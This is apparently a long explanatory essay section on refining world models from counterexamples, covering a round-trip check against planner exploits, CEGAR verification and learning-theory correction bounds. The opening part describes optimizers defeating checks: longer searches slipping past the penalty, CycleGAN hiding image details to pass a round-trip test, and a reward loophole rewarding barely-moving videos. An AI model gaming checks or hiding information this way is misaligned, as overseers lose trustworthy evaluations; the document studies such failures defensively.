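On Wall, the check catches oversized actions because the predicted states show less movement than those actions would produce. It penalizes any plan with this mismatch, whatever route the plan takes and whether or not anyone has seen it before, so one rule covers a whole class of exploits. But the check doesn't correct the world model's wrong predictions, and the exploits would return if someone switched it off. It could also miss errors that keep actions and movement consistent. If a model wrongly predicted that the agent could glide through a wall at normal speed, the actions might match the movement.

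The penalty can lower success where the adversarial rate is low. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, success fell from 67 to 52 percent, and on PointMaze it fell from 100 to 92 percent. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and using the penalty only where that rate is high.

### Could a planner defeat the check?

The check's penalty is part of the cost that CEM minimizes, so every search that uses the check also optimizes against it. Tian and colleagues strengthened this search in two ways. Tripling the samples per iteration left success on Wall about the same, at 78 percent. Doubling the iterations from 30 to 60 lowered it from 76 to 65 percent. That is still far above the 28 percent for CEM alone, but the drop suggests that a longer search finds plans that get past the check. On Cube and TwoRoom, success hardly changed with 60 iterations.

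They did not train a planner to defeat the check or search with gradients, which show directly how to change each action to lower the cost. They note that attackers in image classification have repeatedly got past detectors with attacks designed to evade them.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu and Zhmoginov, 2017) describes a network that passed a round-trip test by cheating. It was trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into the photographs, and it learned to hide details of each photograph in the map as a nearly invisible pattern. Training could adjust both directions of the conversion, whereas a planner can change only the actions. The planner therefore has less room to cheat, but it could still find actions for which the world model and the inverse network make matching errors.

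Other experiments have trained the world model, rather than a planner, against an inverse network. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Minecraft video generators when the network could recover the player's actions from their videos. Human raters preferred the results, and the researchers report no cheating, although models trained to match real footage pixel by pixel had learned to darken the picture. *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a video generator when the actions read from its videos were smooth and within the robot's limits. Robot success also rose by 6.2 points with a second inverse network not used in training, so the generator had not merely learned the first network's quirks. The reward still had a loophole,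 because videos in which the robot barely moved scored well.

The closest test of a stronger planner comes from Boney and colleagues, who used a different penalty, based on a network's estimate of how unfamiliar a plan was compared with the past behaviour it was trained on. They recognized that a planner might exploit weaknesses in such a network too, but argued that theirs would resist this. On a simulated chemical reactor, 10,000 steps of gradient search without the penalty produced a plan whose predicted outcome differed sharply from the actual one. With the penalty, the same search brought the reactor to its target much faster than the engineers' own controller. A penalty can therefore withstand a long gradient search on at least one task, but nobody has yet tried such a search against the round-trip check.

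## Software verification: when abstraction refinement stops and when it runs forever

In the experiments with robots and latent planners, patching stopped because the researchers had finished their rounds or run out of time. Software verification has a patching loop proven to stop, at least for programs with finitely many states. A state is one combination of values for everything a program stores. Verifying a program means proving that none of its runs breaks a stated rule, called a property.

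The obstacle is the number of states. A chip with 500 one-bit memory cells has 2⁵⁰⁰ of them, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, far too many to check one at a time. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues described a way round this in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Their method, known as CEGAR, has four steps:

1. Merge the program's states into blocks, and treat each block as one state of a smaller abstract model. The abstract model can move from one block to another if at least one state in the first block can move to at least one state in the second.
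2. Run a model checker, which examines everything the abstract model can do and looks for a run that breaks the property. If there is none, the program is correct and the loop stops.
3. If the checker finds such a run, replay it on the real program. If the program can really do it, the run is a bug and the loop stops.
4. If the program can't do it, the counterexample is spurious. Split a block so that the abstract model can't do it either, and go back to step 2.

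The abstract model corresponds to the world model, the checker to the planner, the real program to the truth check, each split to a patch, and each spurious counterexample to an exploit.

The rule for moves in step 1 ensures that the abstract model can do whatever the program can do. If the program can reach an error, so can the abstract model, but *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) notes that the reverse doesn't hold. The journal version of the CEGAR paper, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), calls this kind of inaccuracy "one-sided". A clean result in step 2 therefore counts as a proof, although the checker has looked only at the abstract model.

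### A traffic light with two colours merged

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the method with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that the light always eventually returns to red. Suppose we merge green and yellow into a block called "go". The abstract light can move from red to go, because red leads to green, and from go to red, because yellow leads to red. It can also stay in go, because green leads to yellow. The checker therefore finds a run that breaks the property, in which the light moves from red to go and stays there forever.

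To replay this run, we track which real states fit it so far. The light starts at red, then must be green, then yellow. A third "go" is impossible, because yellow leads only to red. Checking three steps is enough because the block contains two states. A real run that stayed in the block for three steps would visit one of them twice, and could then repeat the same loop forever.

The real light could not stay in "go" after yellow, but the abstract light could because its "go" state also included green. The patch separates the two colours, which makes the abstract light identical to the real one, and the checker then confirms the property.

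In larger systems there is more than one way to split a block. Another example has twelve states in four blocks of three, and a counterexample that passes through the blocks in order. On replay, the program reaches only state 9 in the third block, and state 9 has no move to the fourth. The abstract model allowed the move because state 7 has one, although the run never reaches state 7. The patch has to separate 9 from 7, but state 8 could go with either, because the run doesn't reach it and it has no move to the fourth block. Such choices affect how many blocks the model ends up with. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest blocks is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for large cases, so they use a quick rule that puts states like 8 with states like 7.

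### Why the loop ends on a finite system

Suppose the program has *n* states. Every block contains at least one state and no state belongs to two blocks, so there are at most *n* blocks. The loop starts with at least one block, every refinement adds at least one, and no step merges blocks, so there can be at most *n* − 1 refinements. If the loop makes all *n* − 1, each block holds a single state, the abstract model is the program itself, and any counterexample is a real bug.

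A loop that starts with *k* blocks needs at most *n* − *k* refinements. For the traffic light, this limit is 3 − 2 = 1, and the loop took one refinement. As with the five routes, the proof works because progress is never lost. But when CEGAR stops without finding a bug, it establishes more than the five-route loop did. The final abstract model may still allow many behaviors that the program can't produce, but no behavior of the model or the program breaks the property. This is the strongest of the three endings, although it covers only one property at a time.

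The limit of *n* − 1 is usually far above the number of refinements needed. Clarke and colleagues tested CEGAR on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu with about 500 one-bit memory cells, where the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Their program needed three refinements and found a bug that nobody had discovered before. Two other model checkers failed on the same design. (Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified it by hand, from 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600.)

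One reason for the small number is that a property usually depends on only part of a design. In the Fujitsu case, the verification tool simplified away 144 of about 350 variables before the first check. Another reason is that the first blocks already reflect the tests in the program being verified. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program tests only whether *x* = *y*, *x* < *y* and *y* = 2. The nine combinations then fall into five blocks, within which every test gives the same result. The loop has to add only the distinctions that the property depends on and these blocks miss.

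### A program that produces counterexamples forever

The proof fails if a program has infinitely many states, as it does when its variables can be arbitrarily large whole numbers. Verification tools can still divide the states into finitely many blocks using predicates, which are statements such as *x* = 0 that are true in some states and false in others. Two states belong to the same block if every predicate has the same truth value in both, so *m* predicates give at most 2ᵐ blocks. The patch in step 4 now adds predicates.

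The following program raises *x* and *y* together any number of times, lowers both until *x* is 0, and then asserts that *y* is 0.

```
x = 0; y = 0;
while (more input)  { x = x + 1; y = y + 1; }
while (x is not 0)  { x = x - 1; y = y - 1; }
assert y = 0;
```

The assertion always holds, because *x* and *y* are equal throughout. Suppose the refinement loop starts without predicates and removes one false counterexample at a time. The abstract model does not track *y*, so the assertion seems to fail even if the program never raises anything. Adding the predicates *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 removes this counterexample. But after one raise, the model records only that neither variable is 0, which allows *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. One lowering step can then give *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 in the model, and the assertion fails again. The next patch adds *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, but the same problem recurs when the variables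 reach 2.

| Patch | Predicates added | Shortest run that still seems to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = 0, *y* = 0 | raise once, lower once |
| 2 | *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | raise twice, lower twice |
| 3 | *x* = 2, *y* = 2 | raise three times, lower three times |
| *k* | *x* = *k* − 1, *y* = *k* − 1 | raise *k* times, lower *k* times |

Every patch is correct and permanent, but the refinement loop still never ends. Adding the predicate *x* = *y* ends it at once, because the predicate is true at the start and both program loops preserve it. When the second program loop stops, *x* is 0, so *y* must be 0 too.

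Jhala and McMillan describe this kind of divergence in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (2006), using a similar program that only decreases its variables. The useful predicate can be hard to find because it may not appear in the program. *Predicate Generation for Learning-Based Quantifier-Free Loop Invariant Inference* (2012) gives another loop whose proof needs *x* = *y*, where no combination of the comparisons in the program's text would be enough.

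On a real computer, numbers have an upper limit, so if *x* and *y* are 32-bit integers, the loop in the table ends after at most about 4.3 billion patches. Like the double oracle method's limit for Go, this is too large to be useful in practice.

A puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter shows the same contrast without any variables. It starts with the string MI and asks whether four rules can produce MU: add a U to a string that ends in I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues report in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (2003) that refinement never ends if each round calculates exactly which strings the rules produce. It ends after one refinement if the loop records only the remainder when the number of I's is divided by three. The remainder starts at 1, doubling switches it between 1 and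 2, and the other rules don't change it, so it is never 0, as it would be for MU. The less precise calculation succeeds because it discards details that would otherwise lead to new blocks forever.

### Infinite programs that behave like finite ones

The counting proof also works for some infinite programs. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels, such as "error" or "no error", and if every step from one can be matched by a step of the same kind from the other, with the two steps leading to bisimilar states. If we merge states that are bisimilar to each other, we get a smaller system called the bisimulation quotient.

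A program that counts upwards forever and tests only whether the count is even has infinitely many states, but its quotient has two, one for even counts and one for odd. If a quotient has *q* states and each patch separates only states that are not bisimilar, the earlier proof applies with *q* in place of *n*, so the loop needs at most *q* − 1 refinements.

Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser prove a related result in *Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement* (2007). Unlike ordinary CEGAR, their method runs the real program, records only the block of each state it visits, and doesn't explore further from a state whose block it has already seen. It therefore never reports a false error, but it can miss real ones until it has enough predicates. If the program's reachable states have a finite bisimulation quotient, the method eventually builds a finite model bisimilar to the program.

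A finite quotient is sufficient for refinement to stop, but not necessary. The program with *x* and *y* doesn't have one, since a state with *x* = 3 allows three more lowering steps and a state with *x* = 5 allows five. The predicate *x* = *y* still proves the program's assertion, because the proof doesn't depend on how long the program will run.

### Choosing predicates that generalize

A trivial complete method is to list all possible predicates in some order, add them one at a time, and check the program after each. If some finite set of predicates proves the property, this will eventually add all of them. Jhala and McMillan point out that the method is hopeless in practice, because the work grows at least exponentially with the number of predicates.

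Many tools instead take predicates from the proof that a counterexample is spurious. They split the counterexample in two and look for an interpolant, a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and mentions only variables that both parts share. Rümmer (2026) explains this in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* with a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers. It starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and each pass replaces (*a*, *b*) with (*b*, *a* + *b*). The task is to prove that *a* never becomes negative.

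The statement *a* ≥ 0 isn't enough on its own, because it allows *a* = 0 and *b* = −1, which makes *a* negative on the next pass. Rümmer derives the interpolant *b* ≥ 1 from a run with two passes. *b* ≥ 1 and *a* ≥ 0 together hold after any number of passes, which completes the proof. But the same run also has the interpolant *b* = 1, which is true after the first pass and false after the second. An interpolant always removes the run it came from, but it may not help with longer ones.

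Jhala and McMillan make the useful kind of predicate more likely by limiting which numbers predicates may contain. At stage *k*, the loop may use only numbers from −*k* to *k*. It moves to the next stage when it finds a spurious counterexample that the current stage's predicates cannot remove. At stage 0, the predicates *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 are forbidden, so the loop has to use *x* = *y*.

The proof shows that the loop ends if the predicates of some stage *m* are enough to prove the property. Those predicates can also remove every spurious counterexample, so the loop never goes beyond stage *m*. It also can't stay in any stage forever, because each stage allows only finitely many predicates and every refinement adds a new one.

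The method was tested on 13 small programs, most of which filled, copied or joined arrays and strings. All 13 were correct and had proofs of the required kind.

| Tool | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| SatAbs | 0 |
| Magic | 0 |
| Blast, ordinary interpolants | 8 |
| Blast, predicates limited by stages | 12 |

On the five programs that ordinary Blast failed to verify, the numbers in its predicates grew without end or towards a limit too large to reach. The staged version verified 12 programs, each in under 30 seconds, but ran out of time on the last one, whose proof needs the number 200 in a place where the method doesn't allow it until stage 200. The guarantee still held for this program, but the method needed more time to finish. *Relaxed Stratification* later pointed out that enforcing such a limit exactly takes a lot of computation for many kinds of data, and proposed a looser version.

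The guarantee also depends on a suitable proof existing. Jhala and McMillan discuss a program that sets every entry of an array to 0 and then checks that every entry is 0. The proof needs a statement about *all* the entries set so far, but the predicates they use can describe only particular entries, so no number of stages would be enough.

### Widening

A checker can also run forever within a single round if the program has infinitely many states. It finds the possible states by starting from the initial ones and repeatedly adding those one step away until no new states appear. If a loop keeps raising a variable, new states always appear. Widening replaces the growing set with a larger one that is easier to complete, for example by dropping an upper bound that keeps moving. In *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement*, Yavuz (2017) formally requires that widening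 make every growing sequence of sets stop growing after finitely many steps.

Gulavani and Rajamani describe a program in which *x* and *y* start between 0 and 2 and each pass adds 2 to both. The assertion is that *x* = 4 and *y* = 0 never occur together. The upper bound on each variable rises from 2 to 4 to 6, but the difference between them never exceeds 2. Widening drops the upper bounds and keeps the other constraints, which leaves all pairs of non-negative numbers that differ by at most 2. This set excludes *x* = 4 with *y* = 0, and further passes add nothing to it, so the assertion holds.

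Widening can cause false alarms. If the loop stopped at 100 and the assertion was that *x* never exceeds 200, dropping the upper bound would make the assertion seem to fail. Yavuz handles such cases by delaying the widening, so that the checker calculates more steps exactly before it starts to approximate. Each check still ends, but a series of checks with longer and longer delays might not.

In *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking* (2002), Ball, Podelski and Rajamani compared refinement with a hypothetical widening method in which an oracle always picks the right bounds to drop. If this method can prove a property by working backwards from the error, a refinement loop that works backwards can also prove it, without the oracle.

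A refinement loop that works forwards from the start of the program may fail where the oracle succeeds. In the paper's example, the program first raises *x* in a loop that never ends. To reach the error after that loop, *y* would have to equal 25 and then, immediately afterwards, not equal 25. This contradiction proves that the error is impossible, but the refinement loop never reaches it because it keeps adding the predicates *x* = 0, *x* = 1, *x* = 2 and so on. The oracle succeeds by ignoring *x*. A patching loop can therefore run forever on details that are irrelevant to the property.

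### What no method can guarantee

None of these remedies works for every program. If an assertion that is always false is added to the end of any program, it fails exactly when the program reaches it. A method that could settle every assertion would therefore decide whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. Ball and colleagues conclude that no refinement procedure can always find predicates that prove or refute a property.

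If every patch removes its counterexample for good, as *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025) proves for its own patches, and the checker always returns the shortest counterexample, then the refinement loop can run forever only on a correct program. When a program has a bug, the loop has only finitely many shorter sequences of steps to rule out before it finds the bug. But someone watching the loop can't tell whether a bug is coming, because correct and faulty programs can both produce one spurious counterexample after another.

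Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds every error the program can reach, whether or not the quotient is finite. But in general, the method can't detect when it has found them all.

For these reasons, verification tools have a time limit. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) lists three possible results of a check: a proof, a real counterexample, or a timeout, which leaves open whether the program is correct.

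A loop can also get stuck on one counterexample. *Refining Approximations in Software Predicate Abstraction* (2004) describes how this happened in SLAM, a tool whose theorem prover was built for speed rather than precision. SLAM would find a spurious run and add the right predicates to exclude it, but then compute the new abstract model so imprecisely that the same run was still possible. The termination proof for finite systems doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every patch makes a difference.

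Recent tools are designed to reduce the number of refinement rounds or limit it in advance. *NeuroAbs* (2026) simplifies statements in a hardware design and restores the original ones where the simplification causes problems. It first identifies which simplified statements are responsible for a whole set of counterexamples, rather than treating each counterexample separately.

*ConVer* (2026) has a language model write a contract for each function in a program, stating what the function needs and guarantees. If a function doesn't meet its contract, the model relaxes the contract. If the contracts are too weak to prove the whole program correct, the model makes them stricter. One patch can therefore undo another, so the argument that progress is never lost doesn't apply. *ConVer* allows five rounds of these revisions and five of a second method, then declares the result inconclusive.

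*A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms* (2025) treats CEGAR as an exchange between two sides, one that supplies error runs and one that supplies predicates to rule them out. This makes it closely related to the double oracle method. But that method's guarantee of termination in finite games doesn't carry over, because a program with infinitely many states can have infinitely many runs, and there are infinitely many predicates that could be used to rule them out.

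### A car beside a canal

In a hybrid system, a controller switches between a few modes while physical quantities such as position and speed change continuously. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extended CEGAR to these systems. One of their examples is a car on a straight road with a canal to its left. The car's position is 0 in the middle of the road, −1 at the left edge and −2 at the canal. It drives at a constant speed of 2 and starts with a heading of up to 45 degrees to either side. When it crosses the left edge, the controller turns it right at 45 degrees per unit of time.

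The first abstract model ignores how the car moves and has one block for each mode, except the starting mode, which has two. The checker immediately finds a counterexample in which the car drives ahead, crosses the left edge and ends up in the canal.

To check whether this can really happen, we can work out how far the car drifts. It turns along a circle of radius 2 / (π/4), or about 2.55. If it crosses the edge at 45 degrees, it moves another 2.55 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 0.75 to the left before it is parallel to the road. It reaches about −1.75 and misses the canal by 0.25, so the counterexample is spurious. The patch removes the step from the left edge into the canal. In the next counterexample, the car first crosses the road to the right edge.

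For most hybrid systems, nobody can calculate the possible movements exactly, so the researchers enclose them in simple shapes that are certain to contain every path. If a shape exceeded the true drift by more than 0.25, it would touch the canal, and the counterexample would survive even though no real path reaches it. The replay can therefore be inconclusive, which never happens with the traffic light. The loop may also run forever, because the system has infinitely many states and a suitable finite model may not exist.

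Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues argue that a spurious counterexample that survives tight calculations is a useful warning, because it means the system comes very close to failing. They suggest that engineers should then redesign the system with a wider margin instead of calculating more precisely. In effect, this sets a tolerance, and the refinement loop doesn't have to settle borderline cases if the engineers are willing to rule them out by design.

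### What a physical simulator lacks

CEGAR can replay a counterexample on the true program. Because the program's text defines every step, a computer can check the counterexample exactly and find the step at which it fails, which shows what to split. Equivalence queries, which some learning algorithms use to check whether a hypothesis is right everywhere, are an equally reliable source of corrections. No such text defines a robot's surroundings. A real trial tests one plan under one set of conditions, and a failure doesn't by itself show which part of the simulator is wrong.

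CEGAR's abstract model also errs only by including dangers that aren't real, whereas a physical simulator can leave out real ones too. When Ha and Schmidhuber removed most of the randomness from their imitation of Doom, the monsters in it never fired. An abstract model built by CEGAR's rule would include firing if even one shot were possible in the real game. If a search of such a model finds no harmful outcome, the real system has none. The same result in a learned simulator may mean only that the simulator omits the harm, which is a serious weakness in a safety world model.

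The car beside the canal has both features only if its equations are true. The enclosing shapes contain every path the equations allow, but the equations assume a constant speed and a perfectly circular turn. On a wet road, the tyres might slip and carry the car more than 0.25 further to the left, and no replay within the equations would reveal this.

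## Learning from counterexamples: how many corrections are enough

Learning theorists have studied a harder case than software verification, in which a learner can't inspect the truth directly and has only counterexamples to learn from. They have proved limits on how many corrections the learner needs.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes the basic step, called an equivalence query. The learner proposes a hypothesis, a rule that answers yes or no in every possible case. A teacher accepts the hypothesis if it is right everywhere and otherwise returns a counterexample. The teacher can return any counterexample, so a guarantee has to hold even for the least helpful one. In a patching loop, the hypothesis is the world model and each counterexample leads to a patch.

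In one of Angluin's examples, the learner must learn when one poker hand beats another. Suppose it proposes that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could return a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the hypothesis predicts a win but the first hand loses. Or it could return a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, where the hypothesis predicts that the first hand won't win but it does. A player who chose hands using the hypothesis would discover the mistake about the twos but never the one about the queen.

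### Learning an automaton

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of symbols and then accepts or rejects it. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm for learning an unknown automaton. Besides equivalence queries, L* uses membership queries, in which the learner picks a string and asks whether the automaton accepts it.

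Suppose a lamp is on when its button has been pressed a multiple of three times, including zero, and off otherwise. The true automaton has three states. L* keeps a list of strings that lead to different states and a list of endings that it adds to those strings to tell the states apart.

1. L* asks about zero presses (on), one press (off) and two presses (off). One and two presses look alike, so it proposes a machine with two states, in which the lamp goes off at the first press and stays off.
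2. The teacher returns three presses as a counterexample, because the lamp is on.
3. L* adds "one more press" to its endings. After one press, another leaves the lamp off. After two presses, another turns it on. One and two presses must therefore lead to different states.
4. L* proposes a machine with three states, and the teacher accepts it.

*DFA learning*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford, explains why the list of states can't grow indefinitely. If two strings led to the same state of the true automaton, they would give the same result with every ending. Any two strings on the list give different results with at least one ending, so they lead to different states, and the list can hold at most *n* strings if the automaton has *n* states. Each counterexample adds at least one string, and with *n* strings the proposal is correct. Each wrong proposal therefore has fewer than *n* states but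 more than the one before, so there can be at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals. For the lamp, this limit is two, and L* made one.

Membership queries make a large difference. According to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, no method using only equivalence queries can learn every automaton in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. Getting the lexicographically first counterexample each time helps, but getting the shortest one doesn't. In robotics, a membership query corresponds to a trial that the learner designs, like the movements that Bongard and Lipson's robot chose because its candidate models predicted different results for them.

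### Counting mistakes

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a learner that receives cases one at a time, predicts yes or no for each, and then finds out the right answer. A mistake bound is a limit on the number of wrong predictions that holds for every sequence of cases.

Littlestone proves that mistakes and corrections are nearly interchangeable. A learner that makes at most *m* mistakes can propose its current rule and treat each counterexample as a mistake. It then needs at most *m* corrections and *m* + 1 proposals, including the final correct one. Conversely, a learner that needs at most *m* proposals, or equivalence queries, can be turned into one that makes at most *m* mistakes.

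A simple method called halving gives a mistake bound for any finite set H of hypotheses that includes the truth. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit all the answers so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. If the prediction is wrong, at least half the hypotheses on the list were wrong too, and the learner crosses them off. After *k* mistakes, at most |H|/2ᵏ hypotheses remain. The true one always stays on the list, so

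1 ≤ |H|/2ᵏ, and therefore k ≤ log₂|H|.

A thousand hypotheses allow at most nine mistakes, and a million allow at most 19.

Keeping such a list is impractical for most problems, as Angluin notes. Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, doesn't need one. Suppose a plan fails if it has any of *k* hazardous features, out of *n* features in all. Winnow gives each feature a weight of 1 and predicts failure if the weights of a plan's features add up to more than *n*/2. When it misses a failure, it doubles the weights of that plan's features, and when it raises a false alarm, it sets them to zero. It makes at most 2*k* log₂ *n* + 2 mistakes. With three hazards among 1,000 features, the limit is 61 mistakes, compared with 27 for halving, which would have to track 166 million combinations. Doubling the number of features adds only six mistakes to Winnow's limit.

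A mistake bound limits how many mistakes happen, but not when. Littlestone points out that the same case could come up any number of times before a new one exposes an error. Someone who knows that a loop needs at most ten corrections, and has seen nine, still can't tell how long the tenth will take to appear. In hide-and-seek, for example, 270 million games passed before box surfing appeared.

### One code among 1,024

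Suppose exactly one of 1,024 codes opens a lock, and a world model predicts for each code whether it will open the lock. The number of corrections the learner needs depends on which models it may propose.

| What the learner may propose | Corrections in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Only models in which exactly one code works | 1,023 |
| Any model, using the general halving bound | 10 |
| The model in which no code works | 1 |

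Suppose exactly one of 1,024 codes works and a learner has to find it. If the learner can only propose one code at a time, each correction rules out only that code, so it may need 1,023 corrections. If it can propose that no code works, the only possible counterexample is the working code, so one correction reveals the answer.

The proposal that no code works is certainly false, since one code is known to work, but it does well because it is wrong about only that code. Halving arrives at this proposal automatically because, for any given code, 1,023 of the 1,024 hypotheses predict that it won't work. Halving needs at most ten corrections for any set of 1,024 hypotheses, and here it needs only one.

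*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) explains why real systems often face the stricter rule. Engineers usually update a model by changing its parameters within a fixed architecture, so every new version has to come from the same set as the old ones. A majority vote can also produce a model that makes no sense. Suppose three hypotheses rank routes A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A ahead of B, two put B ahead of C, and two put C ahead of A. The majority's predictions form a cycle, so no ranking matches them.

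### The Littlestone dimension

The number of hypotheses is a crude measure of difficulty, since the lock has 1,024 and needs only one correction. The Littlestone dimension is exact for learners that may propose any model. To see how it works, suppose a gripper can lift every whole number of kilograms up to some limit, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The teacher can arrange its questions in a tree:

```
                 Can it lift 2 kg?
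               no /            \ yes
     Can it lift 1 kg?      Can it lift 3 kg?
      no /      \ yes        no /      \ yes
    limit 0   limit 1      limit 2   limit 3
```

Whatever the learner predicts about 2 kg, the teacher can say it is wrong and move down the other branch, then do the same with the next question. Every path ends at a possible limit, so the teacher never contradicts itself, and the learner makes two mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree of questions in which every path has the same length and fits at least one hypothesis.

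A learner can always limit its mistakes to this number, *d*. For each case, it works out which hypotheses would remain after a yes and which after a no, and predicts the answer whose remaining set has the higher dimension. The two sets can't both have dimension *d*, because joining their trees under the current question would make a tree of depth *d* + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

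With 1,024 possible limits, the gripper has dimension 10, because each question can split the remaining limits in half. The lock has dimension 1, because a yes to code 17, or to any other code, leaves only one hypothesis, which no further question can split. Two world models with equally many settings can therefore need very different numbers of corrections.

### When the teacher is a planner

All these limits assume a teacher that can report both overestimates and underestimates, but a planner reveals only overestimates, as it did with the five routes.

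With a planner as the teacher, the best strategy for the lock no longer works. If the model predicts that no code works, every code gets the same low score, so the planner has no overrated plan to test and the loop stops with the lock still shut. If the model predicts that code 1 works, the planner tries code 1 and finds that it fails. That is the least helpful counterexample, as in the worst case above, so the learner may need 1,023 corrections even though the planner isn't adversarial.

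Angluin's *subset query* describes this kind of feedback. The learner proposes a set of cases where the answer is yes, and the teacher returns a case that doesn't belong, if one exists. A *superset query* returns a case the learner left out. Angluin proves that subset and membership queries don't reduce the worst case for the lock, even combined with equivalence queries about single codes. One superset query reveals the code. A planner that always found an overestimate when one existed would be answering subset queries, but a real planner may miss some.

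In the gripper example, the learner has to choose between needing few corrections and being sure of finding the exact limit. Suppose the limit is a whole number of grams from 0 to 1,023, and the planner always tries the heaviest object that the model says the gripper can lift. If a teacher reports both overestimates and underestimates, the learner can find the limit after at most ten corrections. With the planner, a learner that starts in the middle proposes 511 grams. If the true limit is 700, the gripper lifts 511 grams successfully and the loop stops without revealing that it could lift more. To avoid this, the learner would have to start at 1,023 grams and come down one gram at a time, which could take 1,023 corrections. Halving is much faster but may stop at about half the true limit, which may be acceptable if the only aim is to avoid dropping things.

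Looking only at highly rated plans can also speed up the loop. If one of 1,024 plans fails, the planner finds it in the first search when the model scores it highest, but may never test it when the model scores it lowest, as it never tested route E in the first example.

Braverman and colleagues study teachers that are less hostile than the worst case. They call a teacher symmetric if it would return the same counterexample if the hypothesis and the truth were swapped. One such teacher picks at random from the cases where the two disagree. When the learner proposes a wrong code, the two disagree only on that code and the true one, so each correction has an even chance of revealing the answer. The learner needs about two corrections on average, even if it may propose only single codes. For any finite set of hypotheses, a learner that knows how a symmetric teacher chooses needs on average a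 number of corrections at most proportional to the set's Littlestone dimension.

A planner isn't symmetric, because its output can change when the model and the truth are swapped. If code 1 works in the model but the true code is code 2, the planner returns code 1, and after a swap it returns code 2. The result therefore supports adding randomly chosen counterexamples to a patching loop, but it doesn't cover a loop that relies on the planner alone.

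The guarantee also fails if there are infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose the code can be any positive whole number, and the random teacher draws number *n* with probability 2⁻ⁿ until it draws one that the learner's proposal gets wrong. If the true code is 50 and the learner proposes 1, the teacher almost always returns 1, because it draws 1 far more often than 50. The Littlestone dimension is still 1, but no fixed number of corrections is enough for every possible code.

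### Which counterexamples help

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) examines a related loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a learner writes a program, a checker looks for a case where it behaves wrongly, and the learner revises it. A *correctness query* to the checker always returns a counterexample if the program is wrong, so a reply without one proves the program correct. The weaker *counterexample query* can miss an existing error, so it can't provide that proof. A planner answers only the weaker kind, as the failed attacks on KataGo showed.

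In their main analysis, counterexamples show only that a program allows something it shouldn't, much as a planner's failures reveal only overestimates. The learner also receives a stream of correct examples that eventually includes every behaviour the program should allow. Demonstrations can likewise supply information that a planner's failures leave out. One correct example would reveal the lock's code, and recordings of successful heavy lifts would show that the model's limit for the gripper was too low.

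Jha and Seshia then ask which programs the learner can eventually get right when there are infinitely many candidates. They compare arbitrary counterexamples with three special kinds:

- **The smallest counterexample** is no better than an arbitrary one. The learner can find the smallest itself by asking about one case after another.
- **Counterexamples below a fixed size** are strictly worse. A checker that looks only at the first 100 steps can't distinguish two programs that first differ at step 101.
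- **Counterexamples smaller than a correct example already seen** are also strictly worse if the learner can remember everything. They correspond to a common industrial practice of running tests only as long as the known good runs. For the gripper, this would mean never trying anything heavier than it had already lifted, so no test could show that the predicted limit was too high.

A learner with limited memory can solve some problems with the third kind of counterexample that it can't solve with arbitrary ones, because the replies contain information about earlier examples that it no longer stores. The comparison covers only whether the learner ends up with the right program, not how fast, and the learner may not detect that it has finished.

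For finite sets of programs, they relate the number of counterexamples to the *teaching dimension*, the number of examples that even the most helpful teacher may need to identify the right answer. If the learner knows that exactly one code opens the lock, one example is enough. If it is also possible that no code opens it, the teacher would have to show all 1,024 failing before a learner who sees only examples could be sure that none works. A teacher able to prove a whole model correct could confirm this in one reply.

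### Random tests in place of a teacher

Angluin recognized that a human expert might not be able to confirm that a hypothesis is correct in every case. She proposed testing each hypothesis on randomly drawn cases instead. Any case it fails serves as the counterexample, and the learner accepts the hypothesis if it passes them all.

Let *p* be the share of wrong predictions that the learner is willing to tolerate, and δ the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse model. In round *i*, the number of tests is

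qᵢ = (1/p)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

A model that is wrong in at least a share *p* of cases passes one test with probability at most 1 − *p*. It passes all the tests in round *i* with probability at most

(1 − p)^qᵢ ≤ e^(−p·qᵢ) ≤ δ/2ⁱ.

The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ, so the guarantee holds for any number of rounds. The number of tests has to grow because every new proposal is another chance for a bad model to pass by luck.

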